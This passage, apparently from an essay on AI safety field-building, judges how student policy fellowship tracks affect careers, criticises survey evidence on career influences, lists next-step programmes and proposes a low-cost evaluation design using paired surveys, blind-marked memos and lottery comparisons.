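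A track's success also depends on whether participants follow through on their plans after the course ends. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a summary of older surveys, reports that most of 61 participants in an online AI safety course said they would next look for a job, an internship or a fellowship. Such answers are easy to give. At UBC, a few participants expressed interest in an optional project over the reading break, but nobody did one.

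### Doing policy work

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reports that more than 15 members found paid fellowships or full-time roles in what it calls an outlier year. Several of the destinations are in policy, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Most of the others are technical programmes or research organisations.

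The organisers don't divide the placements by track or say how many of the 15 had been fellows. At least one of the 15, Parv, joined as an organiser soon after a dinner with Yixiong and is now chief of staff at METR. They also write that almost everyone in the group who has completed a competitive fellowship showed an interest in AI safety early on. The fellowship may therefore have done less to persuade these people than to find them and help them along, which is still useful.

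Kairos made a larger count, using an AI agent to search for former participants in its programmes and checking the results by hand. It found about 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations. Kairos credits itself with a large share of these moves, partly because of surveys before and after its programmes and partly because many of the people had not taken part in any other organisation's. But its programmes train student organisers and researchers, so the count is little evidence of how attending eight policy dinners affects someone.

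A job title also doesn't show that the work was useful. To judge that, an organiser would need to know what the person produced and whether anyone used it, for example whether a committee cited their brief. Georgia Tech's two responses to federal consultations are closer to this kind of evidence than its list of employers.

### The survey about career influences

Supporters of student groups often cite a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. *Help us launch AI safety university groups*, an appeal for founders of new groups by the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, reports that the survey found university groups to be "the single most common career influence". The published table confirms this. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without prompting, and 82 of 329 (25 per cent) named a university group. The careers charity 80,000 Hours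 came second, with 20 per cent.

The appeal leaves out how Coefficient Giving chose the respondents. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, they were people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and policy organisations. The survey team found them ad hoc, partly through organisations that try to bring people into the field. Respondents knew that a major funder of such programmes was asking, which may have brought those programmes to mind. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism. Many of the groups were therefore probably effective altruism clubs without a governance track.

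*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), which reports a similar survey, shows how narrow such a sample can be. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers to recommend people whose careers they considered especially valuable, then invited 242 of them. Of these, 217 replied, but a high response rate can't correct for leaving out people who were never invited. Rose scored groups by how much they had helped respondents, and groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44 per cent of the points given to groups. A fair number of respondents had also founded or organised the groups they credited, and running a group for two years is a far bigger commitment than attending one for eight weeks.

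The more basic problem is that the 2023 survey started with people who had entered the field, so it can't be used to work out what share of group members did. Those 82 people would be 8 per cent of the members of the groups they named if those groups had 1,000 members between them, but less than 1 per cent if they had 10,000, and the survey is consistent with both.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* offers some support for the claim that a student group can matter a great deal to some of the people who later work in AI governance. It includes an account from Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. Someone in Oxford's effective altruism group told Brewer to apply for a summer research fellowship, which led to a fellowship at GovAI and then a job at Coefficient Giving. Brewer guesses that being around people in Oxford who were thinking about AI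 safety sped up this path by about six months. A Coefficient Giving staff member picked the example, so it may not be typical, but six months is a believable effect for a student group. Organisers would miss an effect like this if they asked only whether fellows changed careers.

### What policy fellows can do next

If a track is meant to lead to policy work, its organizers need to tell fellows what to do after the last meeting. The options vary widely in how much experience they require.

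| Next step | Commitment | Pay | Getting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy brief or public comment | A few hours to a few weeks | None | Open to anyone |
| Washington visit | A short trip | None | Organisers usually choose |
| SPAR, part-time research with a mentor | One term, part-time | Usually none | 6,000 applications for well over 500 places |
| Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce | 12 weeks, 8 hours a week | None | Selective, for mid-career and senior people |
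| GovAI, research track | 3 months, full-time in London | £12,000 | Several rounds, no published acceptance rate |
| Horizon fellowship | Full-time policy placement in Washington | Paid | Selective |

Figures from Kairos, which runs SPAR, imply that the program accepts about one applicant in twelve, or slightly more. Applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, but Kairos thinks many of the additional applications were weaker, so a well-prepared student's chances have probably fallen less than the totals suggest. The figures combine all subjects, so the acceptance rate for policy projects may be higher or lower.

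GovAI has no strict degree requirement, but for its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, it expected the most promising candidates to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience. Applicants submit written answers, take a 20-minute automated assessment, complete a paid work test and then have an interview. A second-year undergraduate who has done sixteen hours of reading will rarely be ready, but a doctoral student in political science might be.

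Arcadia Impact (2026) runs a taskforce that would suit some of the working professionals who applied to Georgia Tech's policy track, though most students won't qualify for it. Its teams write policy papers with guidance from outside experts. The summer 2026 projects included one on how companies should manage what they know about AI incidents under legal constraints.

This leaves a gap between the last meeting of a fellowship and the first programme likely to accept an ordinary fellow. Georgia Tech tried to fill it with research teams led by its own organisers, but expected only two of the six projects to produce something publishable, mainly because people ran out of time. When it asked fellows to plan their own research and offered to help them find mentors, nobody continued independently. Two people came to a small hackathon that UBC held the week before final exams.

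Most of these were technical projects, and a policy brief is much smaller. A group could have fellows draft one page in the second-to-last meeting and revise it in the last. The page would be written for a named reader who has agreed to reply, such as a state legislator's aide. Fellows would leave with a writing sample, which most of the selective programmes ask for first. Georgia Tech's organisers also recommend individual conversations, and its leaders have about four a week with new people. A half-hour conversation about which of these options fits would probably help a fellow more than a careers lecture.

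A trip to Washington is harder to judge. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative helped arrange one for organisers and members it considered especially promising, but hasn't reported the results. Since the people who went were already the keenest, their later success wouldn't show that the trip helped.

### An evaluation a small group could run

A group with 20 to 40 policy fellows a year can learn a good deal about its track's effects with less than 30 hours of work. It needs paired surveys, a short memo that someone marks blind, a follow-up message after a year, and a comparison with applicants it had no room for.

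Each fellow marks their surveys at the first and last meetings with the same made-up code, such as two letters and the last three digits of a phone number. The organiser can then compare each fellow's two sets of answers without knowing whose they are. Questions about actions are useful, for instance "How likely are you to apply for a policy internship in the next twelve months?" The table shows the margin of error for an average change on a five-point scale, assuming a standard deviation of 1 for answers and 0.8 for individual changes.

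| Fellows who answer both times | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.64 | ±0.37 |
| 40 | ±0.45 | ±0.26 |

A change as large as UBC's would be just distinguishable from zero with 40 paired answers, but not with 20. Pairing also keeps the average from shifting just because unenthusiastic people left, though the result then applies only to those who stayed.

To test learning, fellows write a 200-word memo at the first and last meetings, advising an official on a short invented case. They have 20 minutes and can't use a chatbot. The organiser prepares two cases. Half the fellows start with each and switch at the last meeting, so that an easier case doesn't look like progress. Two people from outside the group, perhaps a law lecturer and a former legislative aide, then score the typed memos without knowing who wrote them or when. They could give one point each for naming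 who has the power to act, citing the relevant text, answering the best objection and recommending something feasible.

At five minutes a memo, two markers would need about 13 hours between them for 40 fellows, or under seven for 20. The test also takes up 40 minutes of the track's sixteen hours, but it gives fellows writing practice. Some improvement will come just from having done the exercise before.

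After a year, the organiser asks what each person has applied for, done and written, and what they think they would have done without the fellowship. This requires permission to contact people and a list of names kept separately from the anonymous surveys. Few programmes seem to do this follow-up well. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni of research fellowships, but lists the share still in the field after one to three years as an open question.

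Non-response can bias the results because people with good news are more likely to reply. Suppose 24 of 40 fellows answer and six work in policy. Reporting "25 per cent" would mean assuming that the 16 who didn't answer work in policy at the same rate. The true figure could be from 15 per cent, if none of them works in policy, to 55 per cent, if all do. Looking up public profiles, as Kairos did, narrows the range.

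The comparison group matters because fellows might have changed their plans anyway. Kairos reports that many recent applicants traced their interest to events such as the Hugging Face incident, and a hack during the fellowship could change more plans than the syllabus does. But rejected applicants are usually weaker on paper, so comparing fellows with them makes the track look more effective than it is. To make the comparison fairer, a group can admit the strongest applicants, reject those who clearly don't fit, and draw lots among the rest. Georgia Tech's organisers call their own selection noisy, so a lottery among similar candidates in their crowded autumn term would hardly have worsened their choices. The group should tell applicants about the draw in advance.

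Suppose 24 similar applicants compete for the last 12 places. A year later, four of the 12 who got in and two of the 12 who didn't are working in policy. The difference is 17 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 34, so it could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 100 people on each side, or more than eight years at 12 a year. When a track accepts most applicants, as Georgia Tech's policy track did in the spring, there are few rejected applicants to compare with those admitted.

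Several groups could reach those numbers together by asking the same questions and pooling the answers. Kairos is best placed to organise this because it already works with many of them. It is testing Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants that it hopes could eventually track the effects of such programmes. People can see their own profiles and opt out, but evaluation answers would need to be kept separate from the database, because fellows may not admit that they learned nothing if a future employer could read the answer.

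A single group will learn more from the memos and yearly messages than from the lottery. The memos and messages can show, for example, that nobody learned to name the agency responsible, or that six people wanted internships and none knew when to apply. Organisers can fix both problems by next term. Before the first meeting, they should write down which results would make them change the track. Otherwise they will be tempted to explain away a bad result in May, when everyone is tired and the next team has already copied the syllabus.
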